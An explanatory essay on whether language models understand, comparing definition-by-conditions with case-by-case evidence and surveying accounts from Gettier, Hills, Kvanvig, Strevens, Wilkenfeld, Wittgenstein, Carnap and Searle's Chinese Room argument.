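# Judging understanding by necessary and sufficient conditions or by case-by-case evidence

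## What is being judged, and two ways of judging it

People say that other people understand a sentence, a proof, a tax form or a friend. They are more hesitant to say that animals understand things, and they now argue about whether computer programs that write do. There are two broad ways to decide whether someone or something understands. The condition-based method is to state what understanding requires, or what would guarantee it, and then check whether the person, animal or machine meets those conditions. The evidence-based method is to weigh the signs for and against a particular system's understanding of a particular subject, without first settling on a definition.

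Suppose someone asks a chatbot why ice floats. It replies that most substances shrink when they freeze, but water expands by about nine per cent because hydrogen bonds lock its molecules into an open lattice, so ice is less dense than the water around it. This explanation is correct, but does the chatbot understand why ice floats?

Under the condition-based method, the verdict depends on which condition is chosen. One familiar proposal is that understanding requires words to connect at some point to perception or to dealings with the physical world. By that condition, if the chatbot learned from text alone, it does not understand, no matter how good its answer is or how many more good answers it gives. Someone else may hold that explaining a fact correctly and applying the explanation to new cases is enough for understanding. If the chatbot can do both, it understands by this standard.

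Under the evidence-based method, the correct answer is only weak evidence of understanding, because many textbooks and web pages contain the same explanation and a program could reproduce it. The next step is to ask questions that are harder to answer by copying. Would an ice cube float in pure ethanol? (It would sink, since ethanol is less dense than ice.) What would happen to the fish in a pond if ice sank? If the chatbot keeps answering correctly, and for the right reasons, we conclude that it probably understands why ice floats, at least to a fair degree. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that it supports the conclusion but further facts can outweigh or undercut it. If the chatbot later said that a full glass overflows as its ice cube melts, that mistake would weigh against the earlier successes. Those successes would be undercut if the ethanol and pond questions turned out to be in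 its training text, along with their answers.

### The system and the subject

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train on text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer and act. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which training sets automatically. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how the model makes a prediction. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a first guess at the token's meaning. A series of layers then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The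 last step produces a probability for every token that could come next.

Nobody has to label the training text, because the text itself contains the right answers. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that continues "The sandwich contains peanut" with "butter and jelly". They point out that, on the face of it, the model can know this continuation is likely without knowing anything about what sandwiches or jelly are.

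Prediction is only the first stage of training for the systems people now use. Developers then train them on examples of instructions and good responses, and on the preferences of human raters. Many models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful ones take in images and sound as well as text. So in the ice example, a condition about perception that excludes a model trained only on text less clearly excludes one also trained on photographs of icebergs.

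Engineers can read every number inside such a network and still not know how it arrived at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying the internal representations and computations that produce a model's outputs. In one case reported by Keller and Eisenmann, researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The technique works only for some kinds of prompt so far, but it provides a kind of evidence that examiners of human pupils don't have.

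"Does the chatbot understand?" is still an incomplete question. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, recommend asking "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target, and both must be specified. S could be LLMs as a class, one trained model, that model with internet access, or even the model together with the person who prompts it. A chatbot that fetches an encyclopaedia article on ice before replying is a different S from the same chatbot working alone, and a verdict on one may not hold for the other.

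The kind of understanding being judged varies at least as much. *Understanding in Epistemology*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several kinds that epistemologists distinguish, three of which are relevant here.

- Linguistic understanding is competence with words and their meanings. A child who speaks English understands the sentence "Ice floats on water" without ever having wondered why it is true.
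- Understanding why something is so goes further, to an explanation. Someone who thinks that ice floats because it is cold does not understand why it floats, however sure he feels.
- Understanding a subject matter (philosophers call it objectual understanding) means grasping a body of information whose parts depend on one another. A chemist who understands water can say how its bonds, its density and its boiling point hang together.

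Someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. A physicist who reads no English may understand why ice floats but not understand the English sentence. A student who has memorised many facts about water understands each sentence but may understand very little about water. The chatbot's reply is mostly relevant to whether it understands why ice floats. Giving the reply requires some competence with English, but the reply covers very little of the chemistry of water.

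Even the linguistic kind of understanding is more complex than the sentence about ice suggests. If a reference letter praises a colleague only for punctuality, a competent reader infers that the writer had nothing better to say. LLMs can draw many such inferences, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but the field remains deeply divided over whether a model that draws them understands what it reads.

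### Conditions, from triangles to understanding

A necessary condition for understanding is one without which a thing cannot understand. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees understanding. For example, a triangle must be a polygon (a flat, closed figure with straight sides) and must have three sides. Each condition is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone, because a square is also a polygon, and a slice of pizza has three sides but isn't a polygon, since one side is curved. Together the two conditions are sufficient and define a triangle. A square needs a longer list of conditions, as Swartz (1997) shows, because having four sides is necessary but not sufficient, since a trapezoid has four sides too.

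Let U stand for "the system understands". If N is a necessary condition, then U → N, so a system without N does not understand. If S is a sufficient condition, then S → U, so a system with S understands. But a system with N may still lack something else that understanding requires, and a system without S may understand in some other way. A single condition therefore usually supports a verdict in one direction only. Denying understanding requires proof that a necessary condition is absent, and attributing it requires proof that a sufficient condition is present.

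Everyone agrees on the conditions for being a triangle, and anyone can count the sides. But "understands" has no universally agreed, rigorous definition, as Keller and Eisenmann observe. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand is to see how things hang together, but their accounts diverge rapidly from there, as Chen and colleagues say. A condition such as "grasps the connections" is also hard to check, since people who disagree about whether a chatbot understands are likely to disagree about whether it grasps anything.

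Understanding, unlike being a triangle, also comes in degrees. One person can understand the tides better than another, and both can understand them somewhat. A list of conditions therefore has to specify how much of each is enough. A complete list may also not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's insight that many everyday terms pick out families of cases, and on that basis cautions against expecting a complete and unambiguous specification. Whether "understands" is such a term is disputed. A partial list would still be useful, because one secure necessary condition rules out everything that fails it.

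### Understanding and consciousness

To many people, the word "understanding" suggests an inner life, and they feel that a chatbot without one cannot understand. Much of the literature on machines treats understanding and consciousness separately. Bommasani and colleagues set consciousness aside as a pressing philosophical issue that does not connect easily to AI research. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. According to the paper, LLMs lack both the human kind and phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience), but this does not take away from what they can do with information.

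Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues report that earlier discussions tended to dismiss the idea that it does, while some recent authors hold that something like conscious imagination is essential. In their example, a person knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times as large as the Earth, and then sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The sight seems to deepen the person's understanding, or perhaps to give a different kind of understanding that a being without consciousness could never have. An intermediate position is that experience might be the only way to acquire a proper internal model of something like love, even though the understanding consists in the model and not in the experience.

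The feeling of understanding, the "aha" moment, is a narrower matter. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits his distinction with helping to revive the topic. Psychologists have given it some support. People commonly think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but when they have to explain it, they are often badly wrong. De Regt's point leaves the larger dispute open, since a conscious being can understand something without having this feeling.

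### What understanding is, and how anyone could tell

The constitutive question is what understanding consists in, and the evidential question is how anyone can tell that it is present. An example from the encyclopedia entry on conditions shows how easy it is to confuse the two. "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" may be true because Lambert's remarks make any seminar good, or because he is good at choosing which seminars to attend and then sits in silence. In the first case his presence is the reason the seminar was good, and in the second it is only evidence that it was. Similarly, a correct explanation of why ice floats could be part of what understanding is, or a sign of it.

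The section on understanding in the 2021 Stanford report is organized around this distinction, which it describes as one between metaphysics and epistemology. Bommasani and colleagues outline three kinds of answer to the constitutive question for language. Internalism holds that understanding a sentence means retrieving the right internal representations in response to it. Referentialism holds that it means being in a position to know what would make the sentence true, such as what ice would have to do for "Ice floats on water" to be true. Pragmatism holds that being disposed to use the sentence in the right way is enough, whatever happens internally.

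What a test can show depends partly on which family is right. If pragmatism is right, good use is understanding, and the only question is whether a limited sample of behaviour reflects a reliable disposition. On the other two views, internalism and referentialism, a crude system may pass a behavioural test because of gaps in the test, and a system that has what understanding requires may fail to show it. The report's example is GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, which gave coherent answers or utter nonsense depending on the phrasing of the prompt. The report concludes that internalists and referentialists need methods that look inside the model.

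Two researchers can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about what it shows about understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and answers 83% of the test items correctly. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Of two hypothetical researchers, Dr Benchmark thinks test performance at least partly constitutes understanding and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence and ranks EQUATION higher, because its structure partly captures the process that generated the data. A wider test might change Dr Benchmark's ranking, since LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table, but it would not settle whether performance is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

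Someone who thinks understanding has an essence can still use the evidence-based method. Measles has a clear essence, which is infection with a particular virus, but doctors diagnose it from fever, rash and recent contacts, and change their minds if a laboratory test comes back negative. They did much the same before anyone had isolated the virus, when even someone who believed in an underlying cause could not have said what it was. A philosopher can likewise hold that there is a fact about what understanding consists in, admit that nobody has yet stated it correctly, and judge the chatbot by its answers about ethanol and ponds. The philosopher does need a reason to treat those answers as signs of understanding, and that reason will probably draw on at least a rough idea of what understanding is.

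The condition-based method also needs evidence. Someone who thinks understanding requires an internal model of the world has to find out whether the chatbot has one, and the methods for finding out are fallible. The two methods differ in how they use evidence. The condition-based method uses it to establish whether the system meets or fails a stated condition, and the verdict then follows by logic. The case-by-case method treats it as bearing directly on understanding, so the strength of the verdict depends on the strength of the evidence.

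## Defining understanding by conditions and testing the definition

Philosophers have a standard procedure for finding the conditions that the condition-based method checks. They propose a definition, look for a counterexample, and revise the definition. The conditions are not sufficient if someone meets all of them and still doesn't understand, and a condition is not necessary if someone understands without meeting it.

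Suppose we say that someone understands why a house burned down if and only if she knows what caused the fire. A child whose parents tell her that faulty wiring caused it meets this condition. But if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, many philosophers would deny that she understands why the house burned down. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses such a child to separate knowing from understanding. The obvious repair is to require that the person can also explain how the cause led to the fire. Philosophers would then look for counterexamples to this longer definition.

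### Gettier's counterexamples

The model for this procedure comes from work on knowledge. By the early 1960s several philosophers had defined knowledge in roughly the same way. On their definition, a person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, describes two cases that meet all three conditions without being knowledge. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge, because its truth depends on his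 own coins, which he hasn't counted.

In the second case Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. The Ford turns out to be a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Gettier says both cases assume that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who deduces something from a justified belief is also justified in believing what they deduced. Someone who wants to keep the old definition can reject either assumption, but ordinary reasoning relies on both.

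The definition of knowledge as justified true belief combines two claims, that truth, belief and justification are each necessary for knowledge and that together they are sufficient. Gettier refuted only the second claim. He did not challenge the first, so we can still show that someone lacks knowledge by showing that their belief is false.

In both cases Smith reasons from a false belief, so a natural fourth condition is that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. A case Alvin Goldman published in 1976 challenges this condition. Henry is driving through countryside that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché barn fronts. He looks at the one real barn in the area and believes it is a barn. He doesn't seem to reason from anything false, yet many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, since he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Others say he does know. People who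 disagree about the case can't use it to decide between two definitions, and accounts of understanding face the same difficulty.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Alison Hills builds a repair for the child's case into her account of understanding. In her 2016 paper "Understanding Why", a person who understands why something is so must have the right belief about the reason, and must also have a set of abilities that Hills calls cognitive control. Applied to the house fire, they are the abilities to

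- follow someone else's explanation of why the house burned down,
- explain it in her own words,
- infer from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely,
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, say from a frayed toaster lead to a fire in the kitchen,
- give the wiring as the reason when she hears about the fire, and
- give the right reason for a similar fire.

The child can give the wiring as the reason, but she probably can't do much else on the list. Hills's own example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person who takes someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy. He may have only a dim sense of how this duty supports giving, in which case he can't draw further conclusions from it.

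Peter Lipton describes a possible counterexample to the second requirement, the ability to explain in one's own words. Someone who plays with an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but be able to show this only with the orrery and not put it into words. If he understands, then explaining in one's own words is not necessary for understanding. A defender of Hills could count the demonstration as an explanation, or say that the list describes full understanding and that this man has most of it. The second reply is plausible, but it gives up the claim that every ability on the list is necessary for understanding.

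Other critics accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that this makes it different from ordinary knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red involves an ability, because the driver has to be able to notice when the colour changes. The best reply is that the abilities play different roles. The child learns about the wiring by using her hearing and her grasp of English, both of which she had before the fire. To understand the fire, she has to gain a new ability, which is to reason from wiring to fires. This reply seems right to the extent that it explains why a single sentence can give her the knowledge but usually not the understanding.

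### Grasping how things are connected

Other accounts start from the idea that a person who understands something grasps how its parts are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig's version has three main conditions. The person's information must be at least mostly true, they must grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections within it, and they must have put it together in a way that fits their evidence. How they got that evidence doesn't matter.

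Kvanvig accepts a consequence of that last point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case. A man reads a history of the Comanche dominance of the Southern Plains that gets the facts wrong, but by chance his dyslexia turns every error into a truth, so he ends up with an accurate, well-connected picture of the subject. Kvanvig holds that the man can understand the subject, although his beliefs are true by luck and so are not knowledge.

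Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues instead that understanding is a kind of knowledge and is equally open to Gettier's counterexamples. Duncan Pritchard takes a middle position. Suppose a homeowner asks someone why his house burned down and is told the truth, but anyone else he could have asked would have told him a plausible falsehood. His position is much like Henry's in front of the one real barn, and Pritchard thinks the homeowner understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why. If the informant had meant to deceive him and had told the truth by accident, Pritchard would say the homeowner doesn't understand why either. The surveys the encyclopedia cites on how people judge such cases give only mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck. The disagreement is over whether to call the Comanche reader's state understanding,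 and no further fact about him would settle it.

What "grasping" adds to the definition is also unclear. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complains that writers usually leave this to the reader's imagination. If grasping a connection just means understanding it, the definition is circular. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that a person primarily grasps the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly its relations of possibility and necessity, rather than propositions about them. These relationships form a structure in which some things vary with others. A person who grasps a heating system has a mental map of it and can change the values on the map. If the boiler fails, she can work out how the room's temperature will change and that the electricity meter next door will be unaffected. James Woodward has a similar test, which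 Chen and colleagues summarise as the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions.

This removes the circularity and brings the account close to Hills's, since grasping is now an ability to draw the right conclusions about changed cases. Catherine Elgin also holds that people who grasp how things are connected can do things that others can't. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before.

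Elgin disagrees with Kvanvig that understanding requires true information. Scientists understand the world partly through models they know to be false, such as those with frictionless planes or perfectly rational buyers and sellers. If they gain understanding from such models, truth can't be a necessary condition, at least as Kvanvig states it. The usual reply is that the understanding doesn't come from the false parts of the model. That reply requires an account of what the model gets right, and the most detailed one comes from a philosopher who defines understanding through explanation.

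### Having a correct explanation

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. To show that the explanation must be correct, he uses the example of young earth creationists, who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Even if their story has the form of a scientific explanation and they have mastered every detail, they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is wrong.

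Strevens can say this and still allow for idealised models, because he separates a model's literal content from what a scientist who knows how to read it learns from it. The ideal gas model leaves out the long-range forces between molecules that real gases have, yet physicists use it to explain Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. On Strevens's reading, the model amounts to the true claim that long-range forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. The economists' model of perfectly rational people is correct only if human irrationality makes no difference to what they want to explain, which he thinks is often far from obvious. His reply keeps the condition but makes it harder to check. Before we can decide whether an economist understands a recession, for example, we have to know how much people's irrationality contributed to it.

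Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view, except that he requires only knowledge of the explanation, with no special act of grasping. Strevens gives a counterexample in which Newton's theory of gravity is true, and a reliable source tells a man that Newton's laws, given certain background conditions, entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The man knows the explanation and knows that it is one, but he can't see how the entailment works, so Strevens says he doesn't understand Kepler's laws. Khalifa places understanding on a scale, which Wei describes as running from minimal through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal, so he could reply that the man has minimal understanding and nothing more. The two philosophers would then agree about what the man can and can't do, but disagree about how much it takes to count as understanding.

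Lipton meant his orrery as a counterexample to views like these. If an explanation has to be something that a person can state, then the man with the orrery has understanding without an explanation. Strevens replies that the man does grasp a correct explanation and is just the wrong person to express it. This reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on the word "grasp", which Strevens doesn't try to define. He describes grasping as the basic relation between a mind and the way things are, and says that its nature is perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. He does answer the charge of circularity, by saying that to grasp a fact is to understand that it is so, which is different from understanding why. For example, someone can be vividly aware that the cat is on the mat and have no idea how it got there.

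### Compressed information

Daniel Wilkenfeld tries to do without a primitive notion of grasping. In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) starts from the observation that understanding a thing is connected with being able to manipulate it. Since understanding is mental, he reasons, the manipulations must be mental too, and a person performs them on a representation of the thing. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) says more about which representations are good. On this account, one person understands an object better than another person does, in a given context, to the extent that he can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description.

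The idea of a shorter description comes from statistics. Let D be some data, H a hypothesis about how the data are structured, and L the length of a description. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis that makes

L(H) + L(D | H)

as small as possible. The first term is the cost of stating the hypothesis, and the second is the cost of describing the data with its help. To write out a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 takes a million symbols. A person who has noticed the pattern needs only the rule, the first digit and the number of digits.

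Wilkenfeld supports the account with a true story. A fellow graduate student, who wanted to work fast in an exam, memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general shape of the proof, and reconstructs the rest. She can produce much more than the student could, even though she has memorised much less.

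Compression doesn't always improve understanding, though. A student could notice that a string of similar symbols recurs in the proof, learn a quick rule for those symbols, and memorise the rest by brute force. His description would be shorter, but he would understand the proof no better. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about what understanding consists in for people, who would hardly ever find such a rule useful. Where they do find odd-looking rules useful, he thinks there is usually some understanding as well. For example, knowing that the next splotch in Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* is probably blue tells you something about the painting. The reply works for human beings as they are, but it makes the definition depend on how human memory works.

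A second objection is that Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands that he came home late because a meeting ran long, even though she has compressed nothing. Wilkenfeld answers that his definition only compares people's understanding. His wife has sat through such meetings and can work out much more about this one, so she understands his lateness better than their daughter does. That seems true, but we can no longer tell from the definition alone whether the daughter understands. Wilkenfeld leaves that threshold to the context. For example, someone may understand logic well enough to pass a class but not well enough to chair a logic programme.

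### Family resemblance

Defenders of these accounts have often saved them by turning a strict condition into a matter of degree or by adjusting the verdict on a case. Ludwig Wittgenstein would have expected this. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks the reader to look and see whether all the things we call games have anything in common. As we go from board games to card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses, some shared features drop out and others appear. He compares this to how build, eye colour and temperament overlap among members of a family.

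A concept can lack a single necessary feature without being chaotic. Suppose there are four signs that someone understands car engines: she can explain how they work, predict what a change will do, repair a broken one, and tell a good explanation from a bad one. If four people each have three of these signs, and each lacks a different one, then no sign is common to all four people, yet any two of them share two signs. Philosophers call this kind of concept a "cluster concept". Several features count towards its application, and various combinations are enough, but no single feature is necessary. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the ability to predict similarly, using the range and precision of a person's predictions as a rough measure of how well he understands, but only as one criterion among others.

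"Has at least three of the four signs" is formally a necessary and sufficient condition, but our use of the word "understands" doesn't fix the number at three or determine whether repairing counts as much as explaining. Wittgenstein also thought that a list of alternatives was a poor substitute for a common feature. He compared offering such a list to saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

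Wittgenstein discusses understanding directly in sections 143 to 155. A teacher shows a pupil how to write down the series of whole numbers, and after some mistakes the pupil carries on correctly by himself. Wittgenstein says there is no definite point at which the pupil has gone far enough for us to say that he understands the system. Later he imagines one person writing 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. The watcher may have hit on the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or just thought "That's easy" and continued with 41. None of these events is necessary, since any of the others would do. Even the formula isn't sufficient, because it could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein concludes that we should look at the circumstances in which it is right to say "Now I can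 go on", instead of looking for a mental process that is the understanding.

Wittgenstein's argument is strong against defining understanding by what passes through a person's mind, but weaker against Hills. All the watchers who understand the series can continue it, whatever went through their heads, and Wittgenstein himself says that understanding is closely related to being able to do something. His point about vagueness still applies to Hills, because we can't say how many terms the pupil must write or how many similar fires the child must be able to explain.

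### Suits's definition, and the trouble with resemblance

Bernard Suits thought that Wittgenstein had given up too soon, and in *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defines Wittgenstein's own example, games. In Suits's definition, players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. They follow rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

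The definition fits chess, football and patience surprisingly well. It fits ring-a-ring-a-roses less easily, because the children hold hands, sing and fall down, apparently without trying to overcome anything. A defender can say that this is really a kind of dance, which may be fair but means correcting ordinary usage to keep the definition. Suits has at least shown that failing to see a common feature is weak evidence that there isn't one. People who look for something common to games tend to look at boards, balls and scores, while the feature Suits found is in how the players relate to the rules. Understanding might also have a less visible common feature, although the success of a definition of games is no evidence that it does.

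Critics of family resemblance also complain that it excludes nothing, because any two things resemble each other in some way. Suppose one case has the features A, B, C and D, the next has B, C, D and E, and so on. Each case shares three features with its neighbour, but the first and the fifth share none. A chain like this could lead from a chemist who understands water to a parrot that says "Ice floats". Maurice Mandelbaum also pointed out in 1965 that people are a family because of common descent, which can't be seen in their faces. Two strangers may look alike without being family, while two sisters may look different.

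One can reply by specifying which resemblances count, how much, and which clear cases a new case must resemble. The parrot shares one sentence with the chemist but can't do anything with it, which isn't enough on any sensible weighting. But whoever sets the weights needs a reason for them. If the reason is that these features accompany understanding in the clear cases, we still have to explain how we recognised those cases.

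### The problem of the criterion

Roderick Chisholm, whose definition of knowledge was one of those Gettier attacked, called this the problem of the criterion. It goes back to the ancient sceptics. Chisholm set it out in a 1973 lecture by asking what we know and how we decide whether we know something. To answer the first question we seem to need a criterion, and to find a good criterion we seem to need examples of knowledge to test it on. In his example, we need a way of telling good apples from bad to sort a heap of them, but we can't check that it works unless we already know which apples are good.

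Chisholm saw three responses. Methodists start with a criterion and use it to judge cases. Particularists start with cases and look for a criterion that fits them. Sceptics say we can't do either without already having done the other. Chisholm was a particularist, because he was surer that he knew he had hands than he was of any theory of knowledge. He admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic.

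The search for counterexamples is a particularist procedure. We are sure that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, so we reject the definition that implies he does. This procedure works only when people agree about the case, and they don't agree about the man and his book about the Comanche. A philosopher can then turn methodist, keep the definition and accept whatever it implies. Kvanvig does something close to this when he says that the reader understands. But someone who doesn't already accept Kvanvig's account has little reason to agree.

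The evidence-based method has the same problem. It treats a correct answer to a new question as a sign of understanding, which assumes that people who understand give such answers more often than people who don't. To check this, we would need a group of people whose understanding we had established in some other way, and nobody has an independent test for understanding. Doctors were in a similar position with measles until they found the virus and could compare the rash with a laboratory test.

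In practice most people revise a criterion when it conflicts with a case they are sure of, and change their minds about an uncertain case when it conflicts with a criterion that has worked well elsewhere. Philosophers call the aim of this process reflective equilibrium. The process won't satisfy a sceptic, and two people who start from different judgements may end up with different criteria. It is most reliable for cases close to the ones everyone agrees about, such as the mechanic and the student who has only memorised the proof.

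### Explication

Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) suggests a different aim, explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. People once used "fish" for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could make many more generalizations about the animals that remained. A whale is therefore not a counterexample to the zoologists' concept. An explication can be more or less useful, but Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether it was true.

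*Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) applies this idea to the understanding of a subject matter. On its account, the only necessary condition is that the person commits herself sufficiently to a theory of the subject. How well she understands depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in committing to it. The context determines how well she must understand the subject for us to say outright that she understands it.

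On this scheme, the creationists can use their theory of the Grand Canyon well, but it fits the facts badly. The man who has heard that Newton's laws entail Kepler's has a theory that fits the facts, but he can hardly use it. The reader of the Comanche book does well on both facts and use, and people can argue about his justification without arguing about whether he "really" understands. A yes-or-no answer still depends on how much each dimension counts, which the explication leaves to the context.

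Wei instead uses a system of logic to make the idea of a shifting threshold precise. The formula Uᵢⁿφ means that person *i* meets the *n*th standard for understanding why φ is true. Whoever meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite standard. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may meet the standard of a classroom but not that of an astrophysics seminar, even though her understanding is the same in both. The logic doesn't specify what makes one standard more demanding than another, so it clarifies how degrees of understanding are related but not what understanding consists of.

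P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. The objection is fair when someone wants to understand the ordinary concept, but it has less force when he has a practical purpose that the ordinary concept is too vague to serve.

The choice then depends on the purpose. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, proposes that the concept of understanding why exists to pick out good explainers. An explication built on that purpose would suit someone who needs a teacher, and it would rule out the man who can only point at his orrery. A garage owner hiring a mechanic needs someone who can diagnose an engine she has never seen, even if she can't explain her diagnosis. He could reasonably say that such a mechanic understands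 engines, while the head of a technical college, who needs a teacher, says that she doesn't understand them well enough.

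## Denying understanding because a condition is missing

A single necessary condition is enough to deny that a machine understands, as long as the machine fails it. If L stands for the missing thing, the argument goes like this:

1. Understanding requires L.
2. The system lacks L.
3. So the system does not understand.

A lack argument has two premises, that understanding requires some condition L and that a particular system lacks L, and it concludes that the system does not understand. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

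Writers on LLMs have proposed many things for L, including sense organs, a body, intentions and a concept of truth. One lack argument often depends on another. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argued that LLMs can't assert anything, because only something open to sanctions can make assertions. On their account, LLMs aren't open to sanctions because nothing is good or bad for them, and nothing is good or bad for them because they have no interests. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots are complete thinkers and speakers, count this as three lack arguments, one for each missing condition.

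### The Chinese Room

The best-known lack argument, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), predates LLMs. Searle discusses programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program can answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't include this. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers only simulate thought, as they simulate the weather, but that these simulations are useful.

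Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and some questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

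The full argument against a computer has four steps:

1. Understanding Chinese requires a grasp of what the symbols are about.
2. Searle runs the program and has no such grasp, so the program alone doesn't supply it.
3. A computer has nothing except its program that could supply it.
4. So a computer that runs the program doesn't understand Chinese.

The Chinese room story supports only the claim about the program. The claim that a computer has nothing else to draw on needs a separate defence. Searle thinks that brains produce intentionality (the property of being about something) through their causal powers, and that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He calls the second point trivial, and perhaps it is, but it doesn't specify which powers matter, so nobody can check whether a computer chip has them. He also thinks the details of the program don't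 matter. He says the same arguments apply to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and to any simulation of the mind on a digital computer. If he is right, the arguments apply to LLMs too.

Many critics answer with the systems reply. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the sheets of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. He argues that the whole system is then inside him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks it ridiculous that a person and some bits of paper could jointly understand what the person doesn't. And he warns that if processing information were enough for a mind, we would have to say his stomach has one.

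The fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't by itself show that the system he has memorised doesn't either. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a heart's weight of about 300 grams, so the system could understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. But this gives us no reason to think that it does, and Searle's example of the stomach, which can also be described as processing information, is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that any kind of information processing is enough for understanding.

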